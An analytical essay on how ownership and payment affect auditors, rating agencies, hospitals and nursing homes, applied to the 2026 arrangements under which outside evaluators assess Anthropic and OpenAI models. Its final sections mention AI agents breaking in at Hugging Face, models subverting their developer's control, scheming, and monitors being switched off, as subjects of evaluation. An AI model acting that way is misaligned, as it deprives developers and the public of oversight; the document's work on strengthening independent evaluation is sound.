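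The higher ratings probably did not arise because Berkshire and Davis picked good companies whose quality Moody's recognised before S&P did. Moody's had not favoured the two investors' holdings before its flotation, and the higher ratings did not correspond to a lower estimated risk of default. The market for insurance against default also reacted no more strongly when Moody's changed these ratings, though it should have if Moody's had known more. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a preprint, used a mix of other firms to estimate what ratings Berkshire's holdings would have had if Moody's had stayed unlisted. It also found that the actual ratings were higher and stayed higher.

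Nobody has shown how the favour came about. Buffett testified that he knew nothing about how Moody's assigns ratings. According to the Financial Times, Moody's said that share ownership has no bearing on its ratings and that it keeps analysts separate from the commercial side. Emory Business reports that Rajgopal, one of the researchers, conceded that the study doesn't prove that analysts deliberately adjusted ratings, though he saw plenty of statistical evidence pointing that way. Analysts could have learned of the holdings without anyone telling them, because large American investors must publish what they own.

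Having a listed parent company doesn't seem to stop a rating agency from favouring its parent's shareholders. Goldman Sachs counted as a large, stable shareholder of S&P's parent, McGraw-Hill, for three quarters, and in that time S&P rated the bonds of Goldman's main holdings relatively favourably. That period is too short to conclude much from.

### China separates its audit firms from the state

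Before 1998, almost all Chinese audit firms belonged to a government body or a university. A programme that ended in 1999 required them to separate from these owners and become independent partnerships or limited companies. Many of their clients were partly state-owned, so a local government could have a stake in a company and also control its auditor.

Researchers judged the auditors mainly by how often they issued a modified opinion, which is an audit report that contains a reservation or warning. *Auditor government associations and auditor independence in China* found a sharp rise in modified opinions after 1997 and attributed it to the separation of audit firms from government, which exposed the firms to market risks and so gave them more reason to be independent.

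Gul, Sami and Zhou (2009), in *Auditor Disaffiliation Program in China and Auditor Independence*, compared audit firms that separated from the state with firms that had never had a government owner. After the separation, clients of the former state firms were more likely to receive a qualified opinion, a serious kind of modified opinion. They also reported less profit from sources outside their main business, which managers can use to flatter the accounts. But the same two changes occurred among clients of the firms that had never belonged to the state, where a change of owner can't explain them. Gul and colleagues suggest that regulators watched all auditors more closely at the time of the reform, which would raise p, the chance of getting caught, in the reporting condition.

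New auditing standards had also made Chinese auditors stricter. DeFond, Wong and Li (1999), in *The impact of improved auditor independence on audit market concentration in China*, found that modified opinions became nine times as frequent after the country adopted the standards. Most of this increase probably came while the state still owned the audit firms. Clients were still free to choose a more lenient auditor, and the large auditors, which were the most willing to issue modified opinions, then lost market share. DeFond and colleagues call this a flight from audit quality.

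The separation also made the firms bear their own liabilities, which the government had previously covered. The firms could therefore have become stricter because they lost their government owner, because they now risked paying damages, or because they were supervised more closely. Only the first explanation concerns who controls the auditor, and evidence from firms that never had a government owner suggests that it wasn't the main one.

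### How much of their own money partners can lose

An audit firm's partners can also change its legal form without selling it. This mostly affects how much they lose if someone sues them successfully (L in the reporting condition). The table shows whose money is at risk when damages exceed what the firm has.

| Legal form | The firm's own assets | Personal wealth of the partner at fault | Personal wealth of the other partners |
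|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited partnership | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Limited liability partnership (LLP) | At risk | At risk | Protected |
| Limited company | At risk | Protected | Protected |

For example, suppose a firm has $50 million and a court awards $150 million against it. In an unlimited partnership, the partners lose the $50 million and may together have to pay up to $100 million more from their own savings. In an LLP, only the partner who was negligent has to contribute personally, and in a limited company nobody does.

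Britain allowed limited liability partnerships (LLPs) from 2001, after claims against its six largest audit firms had risen from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability*, studied 392,987 audits by 95 British firms from 1999 to 2008. During that time, 38 of the firms became LLPs, in different years, and the 57 that kept unlimited liability served as the comparison group.

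Theory doesn't predict whether audit quality should rise or fall when a firm becomes an LLP. Partners have more reason to be careful with their own audits, because care now protects their house and savings, but less reason to check a colleague's work. Lennox and Li measured how often auditors modified their opinions, and used two measures of how far clients seemed to have adjusted their profits through accounting estimates. None of the three changed significantly when a firm became an LLP. The firm's audit fees and market share didn't fall either, so clients apparently didn't think its audits had become worse.

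The firms that converted did shift towards riskier publicly traded clients. Limited liability therefore seems to have affected which clients a firm accepted more than how strictly it audited them. Firms chose whether to convert, and larger firms and those with riskier clients were more likely to do so. The method accounts for lasting differences like these, but not for a firm that converted because it already planned to change how it worked.

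*Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism* (Firth and colleagues, 2012) examined 5,007 audits of listed Chinese companies from 2000 to 2004 and found that partnerships were more likely than limited companies to issue modified opinions. It also followed 14 audit firms that changed from partnerships to limited companies. Their continuing clients were less likely to receive a modified opinion after the change, based on 102 audits before it and 333 after.

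The two kinds of firm differed only in their audits of companies in financial trouble, where an auditor has to decide whether to warn that the business may not survive. A clean report is most likely to lead to a lawsuit in these cases, so the result fits the explanation that partners were protecting their own money. But a firm that feared lawsuits might have become a limited company for that reason, and some local authorities had pushed firms towards a particular form. Firth and colleagues adjust for firms' choices of form and clients' choices of auditor, but these adjustments depend on a good model of why people made those choices.

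China later reversed the change. From 2010 it required all audit firms to convert from limited companies to LLPs, which put negligent partners' personal wealth at risk again. He, Pan and Tian, in *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour*, found that firms then issued more modified opinions, including more warnings that a client might not survive, allowed clients less room to adjust their profits, and charged higher fees. Because conversion was mandatory, these results are less likely to reflect cautious firms choosing to become LLPs.

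These results may differ because the reforms changed protection for different people. In both Chinese reforms, the partner who did the audit gained or lost personal protection, and the strictness of reports changed. The British reform protected only that partner's colleagues, and strictness stayed about the same. Lennox and Li offer this explanation for the difference between their result and the first Chinese one. They also suggest that British courts, regulators and auditors' concern for their reputations may keep them careful whatever their legal form. A rise in modified opinions doesn't necessarily mean that opinions became more accurate, since a partner whose own assets are at risk may add a warning that the evidence doesn't justify.

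Becoming an LLP may still change how a firm organises its work. Chi and Pan (2021), in *Legal liability, audit manpower allocation and audit quality*, found that after Japanese firms became LLPs, they used fewer signing partners on each audit and charged more.

Partners owned the British firms before and after the change, so these studies provide more evidence about liability than about ownership. They also suggest that a penalty works best when it falls on the person who decides what goes in the report.

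### Who may own an audit firm

Lawyers and accountants have long worried about outside owners. When the Australian law firm Slater & Gordon listed its shares in 2007, it warned investors that its lawyers' duties to courts and clients might conflict with shareholders' interests. Some legal scholars had argued that a listed firm would succeed only by giving sound advice, because its share price would reflect its reputation. Moody's experience is evidence against that argument, at least in a trade where the customer wants a favourable verdict.

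The European Union's Audit Directive of 2006 requires qualified auditors or approved audit firms to hold a majority of the votes in an audit firm and to fill a majority of the seats on its management body. It also requires member states to ensure that owners do not interfere in audits in ways that threaten the auditor's independence. But the voting rule does not limit outsiders' share of the profit, so a firm could comply with it while an outside investor held 49% of the votes and received 80% of the profit.

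This rule would stop investors from outvoting the auditors, but Moody's changed without anyone outvoting its analysts. According to the former employees, managers whose own rewards had come to depend more on profit used pay and promotion to change what analysts did. Auditors who hold most of the votes could still run their firm in the same way if their income depended on the price an outside investor would pay for the firm.

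US state laws generally require certified public accountants to own a majority of any firm that performs audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also has independence rules, which cover an auditor's ties to the companies it audits and forbid it, for example, to own shares in them. Rules about ties are better suited to the kind of conflict that Berkshire's holdings created, but they can miss it if they are too narrow. Kedia and colleagues describe a European proposal to stop rating agencies from rating securities issued by anyone who owned 10% or more of the agency. It would have covered Berkshire's own bonds but not those of the companies Berkshire had invested in, which were the ones Moody's appeared to favour.

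Private equity firms have tested these rules since 2021, when TowerBrook invested in the American accounting firm EisnerAmper. In the usual American deal, the firm splits in two. The accountants keep the company that signs audits, which satisfies the state ownership laws. The investor buys into a second company, which does the tax and consulting work and supplies the audit company with staff, offices and technology for a fee. The audit company therefore can't operate without a business that largely belongs to others.

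The audit partners often hold shares in the second company too, so they gain if the investor sells it at a higher price. The investor may sell within a few years. For example, New Mountain Capital invested in the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman in 2021, and Blackstone agreed to buy its stake in early 2025.

Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned in August 2022 that such restructurings could put auditors' independence at risk. Firms had to consider whether the investor, and other companies it controlled, would count as part of the audit firm under the SEC's rules. A private equity firm may control dozens of companies, and an auditor that belongs to the same group can't independently audit any of them. In 2025 the ethics committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants consulted on whether to change its own independence rules for split firms.

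It is harder to tell whether audits have become worse, partly because private companies in the United States need not publish their accounts. Britain is a better place to look because private companies there file theirs publicly. In late 2024 the private equity firm Cinven agreed to buy a majority stake in Grant Thornton's British business. Researchers could repeat Lennox and Li's method by comparing Grant Thornton's audits with those of similar firms that remain partnerships. A study of one firm would provide only weak evidence, as with Moody's, but several deals at different dates would let researchers separate the effect of the new owners from other changes in the same year.

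## Do hospitals and nursing homes behave differently under different owners?

In health care, charities, companies and public bodies often do the same job, sometimes for the same payer at the same price. Researchers can therefore compare how each kind of owner responds when financial incentives change, which they can rarely do with inspectors.

### California pays more for poor patients

In the early 1990s, hospitals in California began to receive extra federal money for treating the poor. Hospitals with a large enough share of poor patients earned more for each patient covered by Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Medicaid patients had been financially unattractive, and many of them went to public hospitals. The extra money made them worth competing for, but it did not do the same for people without insurance.

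Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used this change to compare the three kinds of owner. Non-profit and for-profit hospitals both took in more Medicaid patients, drawn largely from public hospitals, and left the uninsured to the public sector. Neither spent the new money on better care, and most of it went into financial assets. Duggan concluded that the people running private non-profit hospitals were just as responsive to financial incentives as those running for-profit ones, and no more altruistic.

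Public hospitals hardly responded. According to NBER's *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a plain-language summary of the study, local governments tended to cut their subsidies to public hospitals when the hospitals' revenues rose. If a county hospital earned an extra $10 million and the county then withheld $10 million, its managers gained nothing by attracting more patients. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, meaning that the owner covers the organisation's losses and takes back its gains. The federal government paid out several billion dollars in the first five years, and virtually none of it paid for additional medical care. Duggan found no improvement in the health of the poor.

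A charity devoted to the poor would also have admitted more of them once someone offered to pay, so the non-profits' similar response doesn't by itself show that they were selfish. They also saved the money, which is better evidence, since such a charity would presumably have spent some of it on nurses or equipment. They may have been saving for later years, but for-profit hospitals were saving too. The result also fits badly with Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that extra money makes a non-profit less tempted to skimp. In their model, d would be close to 1, because the managers seem to have valued a dollar in the hospital's account almost as much as an owner values a dollar of profit.

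Horwitz's *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* examined more than 30 medical services at general hospitals in American cities from 1988 to 2000. It found that non-profit, public and for-profit hospitals specialised in different services depending on how profitable the services were, which was best explained by their different objectives. This can be true even if, as other research finds, private hospitals behave alike in some ways. A non-profit hospital might keep a loss-making psychiatric ward that investors would close, and still pursue a new subsidy as eagerly as a for-profit rival.

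### Why studies of hospital quality disagree

Many more studies have compared the quality of care under different owners, and their results conflict. Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, reviewed 46 American studies to find out why. Of the 31 that measured patient outcomes, most found no significant difference in deaths or complications between non-profit and for-profit hospitals. Most of the studies with national data found more short-term deaths at government hospitals than at non-profit ones.

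Many of the disagreements came from the researchers' methods. About a third of the studies didn't adjust for patients' other illnesses, and these tended to find that for-profit hospitals were worse than non-profits. The studies that did adjust found no significant difference. For-profits also did worse in studies of heart patients, but not in studies of deaths from all causes. Researchers found no significant gap between government and non-profit hospitals when they used individual patients' records, but government hospitals looked worse when they compared whole hospitals. This suggests that government hospitals treat sicker people, much as public inspectors tend to visit sites that have already drawn complaints.

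Combining the studies doesn't settle whether ownership affects quality of care, because the United States has fewer than 6,000 hospitals and many studies cover the same ones. In *Hospital ownership and quality of care* (2008), Eggleston and colleagues conclude that the effect of ownership seems to depend on region, market and period.

Hospitals with different owners may differ in price even when the quality of their care is similar. *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care* (2001) compared Medicare patients hospitalized with one of four common conditions. Medicare paid more over the first six months for patients at for-profit hospitals, but they were no more or less likely to survive or to recover their physical and mental abilities.

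### Nursing homes

The difference between owners is clearer in nursing homes, whose residents are often too frail to judge their care or move elsewhere. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant differences favoured non-profit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in 3. The table gives the review's combined estimates, as reported in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*.

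| Measure | Non-profit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or quality of staffing | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Residents with pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

Non-profit homes had more or better-qualified staff, and fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers (sores caused by lying or sitting too long in one position). The other two measures also favored non-profit homes, but those differences could be due to chance. Comondore and colleagues estimated that the United States would have about 7,000 fewer ulcers if non-profits ran every home. They also warned that many other factors may affect the quality of an individual home.

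*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official quality audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories but charged about 10% less, so some of the gap may reflect residents choosing lower prices over higher quality. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between non-profit and for-profit homes. Publicly run homes had more staff and more single rooms, while privately run ones did better on measures of how staff carried out the care.

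### When private equity buys a nursing home

Comparisons between nursing homes can't rule out that different owners attract different residents. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the same homes before and after a sale, using 1,674 American homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. It leaves out non-profit homes, so it compares one kind of for-profit owner with others, as the studies of Moody's flotation did.

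Private equity firms typically buy a business mostly with borrowed money, put the debt on its books, and sell the business within three to seven years. Fund managers usually receive 20% of the gain. They therefore have stronger reasons than most owners to raise profits quickly.

After a sale, homes admitted healthier patients, which would hide some of any decline in care. Adjusted for the illnesses on patients' records, the death rate during a stay and the 90 days after it rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to homes that were not sold. To account for differences that the records miss, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to choose a home nearby. Whether a private equity firm owns one of the closest homes has little to do with how ill someone is, so distance assigns patients to owners somewhat like a lottery. Measured this way, private equity ownership raised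 the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. If that is right, about 22,500 more people died over twelve years than would have died under other for-profit owners.

The extra deaths fit with changes in staffing. Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who help residents move and keep them clean, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient, while registered nurses worked about 10% more. Regulators watch the number of registered nurses closely, so owners may have cut the staff who were checked less, as Hart and colleagues' theory of contracting would predict. Interest payments more than tripled, and rent rose by about 77%, partly because owners often sell the building and have the home rent it back. The homes' reported profits did not change.

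It is less clear which feature of private equity did the damage. Gupta and colleagues found that staffing and quality ratings fell more in homes that already had large debts before the sale, and in those bought by funds specialising in health care. The falls were not significantly larger under older funds, which have less time left to repay their investors. Debt and strong rewards for profit are therefore better supported as explanations than impatience alone. But nearly all private equity owners are impatient, so comparing funds might miss an effect of impatience that they share.

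Other researchers have found less harm. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five Ohio chains that found little evidence that quality declined for long-term residents. They also cite a study in which staffing rose after a purchase where homes faced a lot of competition but fell where they faced little. Even in their own data, patients willing to travel past a private equity home to reach another would have been no worse off in the private equity home.

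### Which findings apply to auditors?

A nursing home owner who skimps on care saves money and hopes that customers won't notice. An auditor's customer, however, may be paying for leniency. The health care studies therefore measure how much owners skimp, and are weak evidence of how far they would bend a verdict to please someone. The staffing results suggest that a non-profit auditor might run more of the tests it had promised, but they don't show whether it would publish a result that its biggest client wanted to bury.

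Duggan's finding that non-profits respond to money supports the suspicion that a charity auditor that depends on fees weighs lost business much as a company does. But Duggan's test could not measure a charity's attachment to its purpose, m in the reporting condition, because the Californian programme paid hospitals to treat poor people, which a charity would approve of anyway. That attachment could still hold a charity back when an auditee pays for leniency, because the auditee is asking it to act against its purpose.

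Auditors might also choose clients the way hospitals choose patients. If a government paid a fixed amount per audit, for-profit and non-profit auditors might both prefer developers with tidy records and cooperative staff, and leave the difficult cases to a public body. The public body would then look slow and expensive, and comparing costs per audit without adjusting for difficulty would repeat a mistake from the hospital literature.

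Soft budgets would also weaken an auditor's response to financial incentives, which could help or hurt. If the treasury would cover the loss of a €1 million contract, a public evaluator has no financial reason to soften a report to keep it. But if the evaluator earns a bonus for accurate readings, like the one auditors competed for in Gujarat, the treasury may cut its grant by the same amount, which would cancel the incentive. Public evaluators would therefore need other rewards for good work, such as promotion or more freedom to choose their research. A minister who wanted a softer report might also stop the treasury from covering the loss, leaving the evaluator with a financial reason to give in.

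Gupta and colleagues could assess nursing homes by counting deaths within 90 days, but a fault that an auditor missed may stay hidden for years. Families also seem to have paid little attention to the ratings that regulators publish for nursing homes. Admissions rose by about 3% after private equity purchases, although the ratings fell. If families don't respond to falling ratings, users of an AI model are unlikely to punish an auditor for skipping a test they don't know about.

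The most useful lesson for AI auditing comes from how nursing homes are paid. Government provides about 75% of the average American nursing home's revenue, at a daily rate that doesn't depend on the quality of care. Gupta and colleagues found that quality ratings fell only in homes that relied more than most on Medicare. Similarly, an auditor paid a flat fee from a common fund wouldn't need to please the companies it audits, but it would keep whatever it didn't spend.

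Suppose the fund pays €200,000 a year to test one developer's models. Doing the work properly costs €180,000, and rerunning last year's script costs €60,000. A company that reruns the script gains €120,000 a year. A charity gains the same amount, but with d = 0.5 that is worth only €60,000 to its managers. A private equity owner who expects to sell the firm for ten times its annual profit gains €1.2 million on the sale, as long as the buyer doesn't find out how the firm made the saving.

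Pooled funding would therefore remove much of an auditor's reason to be lenient, but the auditor would still have a reason to skimp on the work. The more an audit contract resembles Medicare, the more the nursing-home evidence applies to it. Ownership could then matter more for how thorough the audit is than for how honest the verdict is. In Gujarat, the flat fee came with back-checks, so a firm that skipped its sampling risked getting caught.

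Private equity could also take money out of audit firms in much the same way as it does from nursing homes. The audit half of a split American accounting firm pays the investor-backed half for services, much as a nursing home pays rent for a building it used to own. If those charges rise, the audit half has to save elsewhere. It would probably keep the senior accountants whom the rules require and cut the hours of junior staff, who do most of the checking. The 11% rise in deaths can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on audits, because it reflects how frail the patients were and how Medicare paid for them. To measure that effect, a regulator could require audit firms to report hours by grade of staff before and after a sale, much as Medicare requires nursing homes to report nurses' hours.

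## Who owns the AI evaluators, and on what terms do they work?

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements with six private evaluators: three non-profits, a public benefit corporation and two other companies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, studies what AI agents can do and whether developers might lose control of them. SecureBio, also a non-profit, works on preventing engineered pandemics and tests whether models could help someone cause one. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. It began as a non-profit project and is now a public benefit corporation. Goodfire, which has outside investors, studies the computations inside models, a field called interpretability. Faculty, a British AI company, now belongs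 to Accenture, a listed consulting firm.

| Evaluator | Owner | Main income | Who pays for an assessment | Access | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations | Its donors; developers supply free computing | Anthropic: close to an employee's. OpenAI: records of one large training run | Anthropic: no approval needed, narrow redactions. OpenAI: reports planned |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Grants and donations | Unclear | One chapter of Anthropic's risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
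| Transluce | Non-profit | Donations | Unclear | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Reports planned |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Grants at first; now also commercial work | The developer, at a market rate that doesn't depend on the result | Selected OpenAI models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | Company with outside investors | Investors and customers | Unclear | The inside of OpenAI's models during training | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
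| Faculty | Accenture | Consulting and software | Anthropic | Planned to be close to an employee's | Not yet settled when announced |

Evaluators may have been paid in the cases marked "unclear" in the table. According to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI has offered earlier outside testers payment or free use of its models, and no payment depended on the findings.

### Anthropic's three tiers

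Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. By mid-October Anthropic was sorting its evaluators into three tiers, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR was the only evaluator in it.

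These terms were negotiated hard. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and the internal tools its own risk teams use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic says it will generally try to share it, after an internal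 review, when an assessment requires it.

The six also work apart from METR's other staff, who can't see their material even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but most of METR can't check how the six have read the evidence, so a mistake that a colleague would normally catch in review could reach the public.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. How much an unjustified redaction embarrasses Anthropic therefore depends on whether people care about METR's complaint.

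SecureBio is a non-profit too, but it is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards.

Caution is reasonable in biology, because a precise account of a gap in the safeguards could help someone build a weapon. But METR's terms would address that risk, because they let Anthropic remove dangerous details without letting it block the whole report. A developer with the power to approve reports can block them entirely, which can distort the public record even if every published report is honest. Suppose, hypothetically, that evaluators carry out ten reviews and three are critical. If the developer blocks two of the critical ones, only one in eight published reviews is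 critical, instead of three in ten.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture on 18 September. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Faculty's staff will try to make models misbehave, assess whether models behave as intended and test their safeguards. The staff are to have access comparable to an employee's, though Anthropic said the details were "still being worked out". The deal isn't exclusive on either side, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

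Anthropic pays Accenture directly for in-house AI safety evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Accenture also earns money by helping its own customers use Claude. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. A damning evaluation of Claude would make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell their services, even if Anthropic took no offence. American law has restricted this kind of conflict in financial audit since the Enron scandal.

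Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so it could easily afford to lose a developer that paid it $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the total. But Faculty, a much smaller business, employs the people who write the evaluation, and Anthropic may be by far their most important client. Arthur Andersen was also very large, but its Houston office depended heavily on Enron.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for an independent embedded evaluator. The evaluator should not belong to or answer to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. The conditions don't rule out developers paying for evaluation, so Apollo's way of charging would meet them.

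### One evaluator under two sets of terms

METR produced its 5 November reports under older agreements. For METR's study of how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just a few agreed categories. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR therefore worked at Anthropic under two different redaction rules that autumn.

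The study was fairly small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

On the same day METR published another assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the same broad right to redact here, and METR still published a conclusion unfavorable to the company. In both reports METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

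Broad redaction rights therefore seem to have removed evidence more than conclusions. This is reassuring about honesty, but readers can't see what METR decided not to write. METR admitted to such omissions in its earlier pilot with several developers. The developers supplied their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, received private reports, and approved which non-public information METR could use in the public report.

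The narrower rule might not have saved much of the evidence in November. The agreed categories might include training methods and computing, in which case an embedded evaluator couldn't publish what was driving the speed-up either.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had also let outsiders investigate a specific problem, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The reports by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, came out in August alongside OpenAI's own. By then Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI needed a believable explanation and had little to gain from suppressing the investigators' work. An evaluator looking for unknown faults can't count on a company having so little reason to suppress its findings.

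On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, their access can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

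Apollo has published its terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control;
- demanding tests don't provoke models into attempting it;
- models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally;
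- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo also has access only to agreed models and for agreed periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or give away intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

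A further rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions that someone switched off a monitor for two days during training. Apollo can look for a log that shows the gap, or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If Apollo finds no log and OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions, but presumably not what the engineer said. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether the monitor had been switched off or the engineer was mistaken.

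The rule makes some sense, because engineers get things wrong and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark doesn't. But when Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI also learns what Apollo has heard, and if the approved list is short, the company might work out who said it. An engineer who realises this may say nothing.

METR has a looser brief. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. It can sample partly trained versions of the model and see the monitoring records. The two organisations have also agreed in principle that METR will test OpenAI's monitors.

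Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after the main training. This may be a good use of a small team, since a flaw in those tests would affect every model OpenAI tests with them.

Goodfire will put its interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training runs and help debug them. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that Goodfire turned down an approach from OpenAI to buy it. Having the developer as the client is a problem here only because OpenAI announced this work together with three assessments meant to inform the public, and said the programme supports its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

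### What critics want at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing, and an evaluator can't easily request a conversation about something it hasn't thought of.

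OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Seven weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, which supports the critics. It now calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

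By early December, Nightingale researchers were warning that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). For example, a single clear case of a model subverting its controls would refute the claim about internal use, but no number of harmless cases would prove it. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found nothing, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 was bad. With a million internal sessions a month (an invented figure), almost 1,000 could still be bad. The calculation only works if the sample is random. If OpenAI chooses which models and weeks Apollo sees, a clean result is weak evidence about the others.

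Wide access doesn't solve this by itself. When Anthropic gave METR access, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they receive as much material as employees do, and will spend most of their time keeping up with it while also designing their own tests. He added that large banks, the example Anthropic uses to explain its programme, get whole teams of resident examiners.

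A narrow question can be sensible for a small team, provided the team chooses it. METR's arrangement at OpenAI is a compromise in which the two agree on the training run and METR decides what to look for in it. Apollo's four claims are clearer and easier to report on, but a serious problem could fall outside all four, and Apollo's agreement might give Apollo no way to pursue it.

### Refusing fees and charging them

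METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and its rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, according to its description of its funding. Its government supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

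This policy depends on generous donors, so an evaluator with less appeal to donors couldn't copy it. METR competes for staff with the developers it assesses, and has said that its hiring depends on fundraising because those developers' pay is rising. METR publicly lists its supporters, which include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts.

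Refusing fees doesn't end METR's dependence on developers either. OpenAI, Anthropic and others give it free tokens, which it uses for research as well as for assessments. METR acknowledges that this encourages it to stay on good terms with them. The tokens would matter less if METR could buy the same access elsewhere, but only a model's developer can offer it before release. In the reporting condition, R is what a truthful auditor stands to lose, and METR's policy removes the fee from R but not the access.

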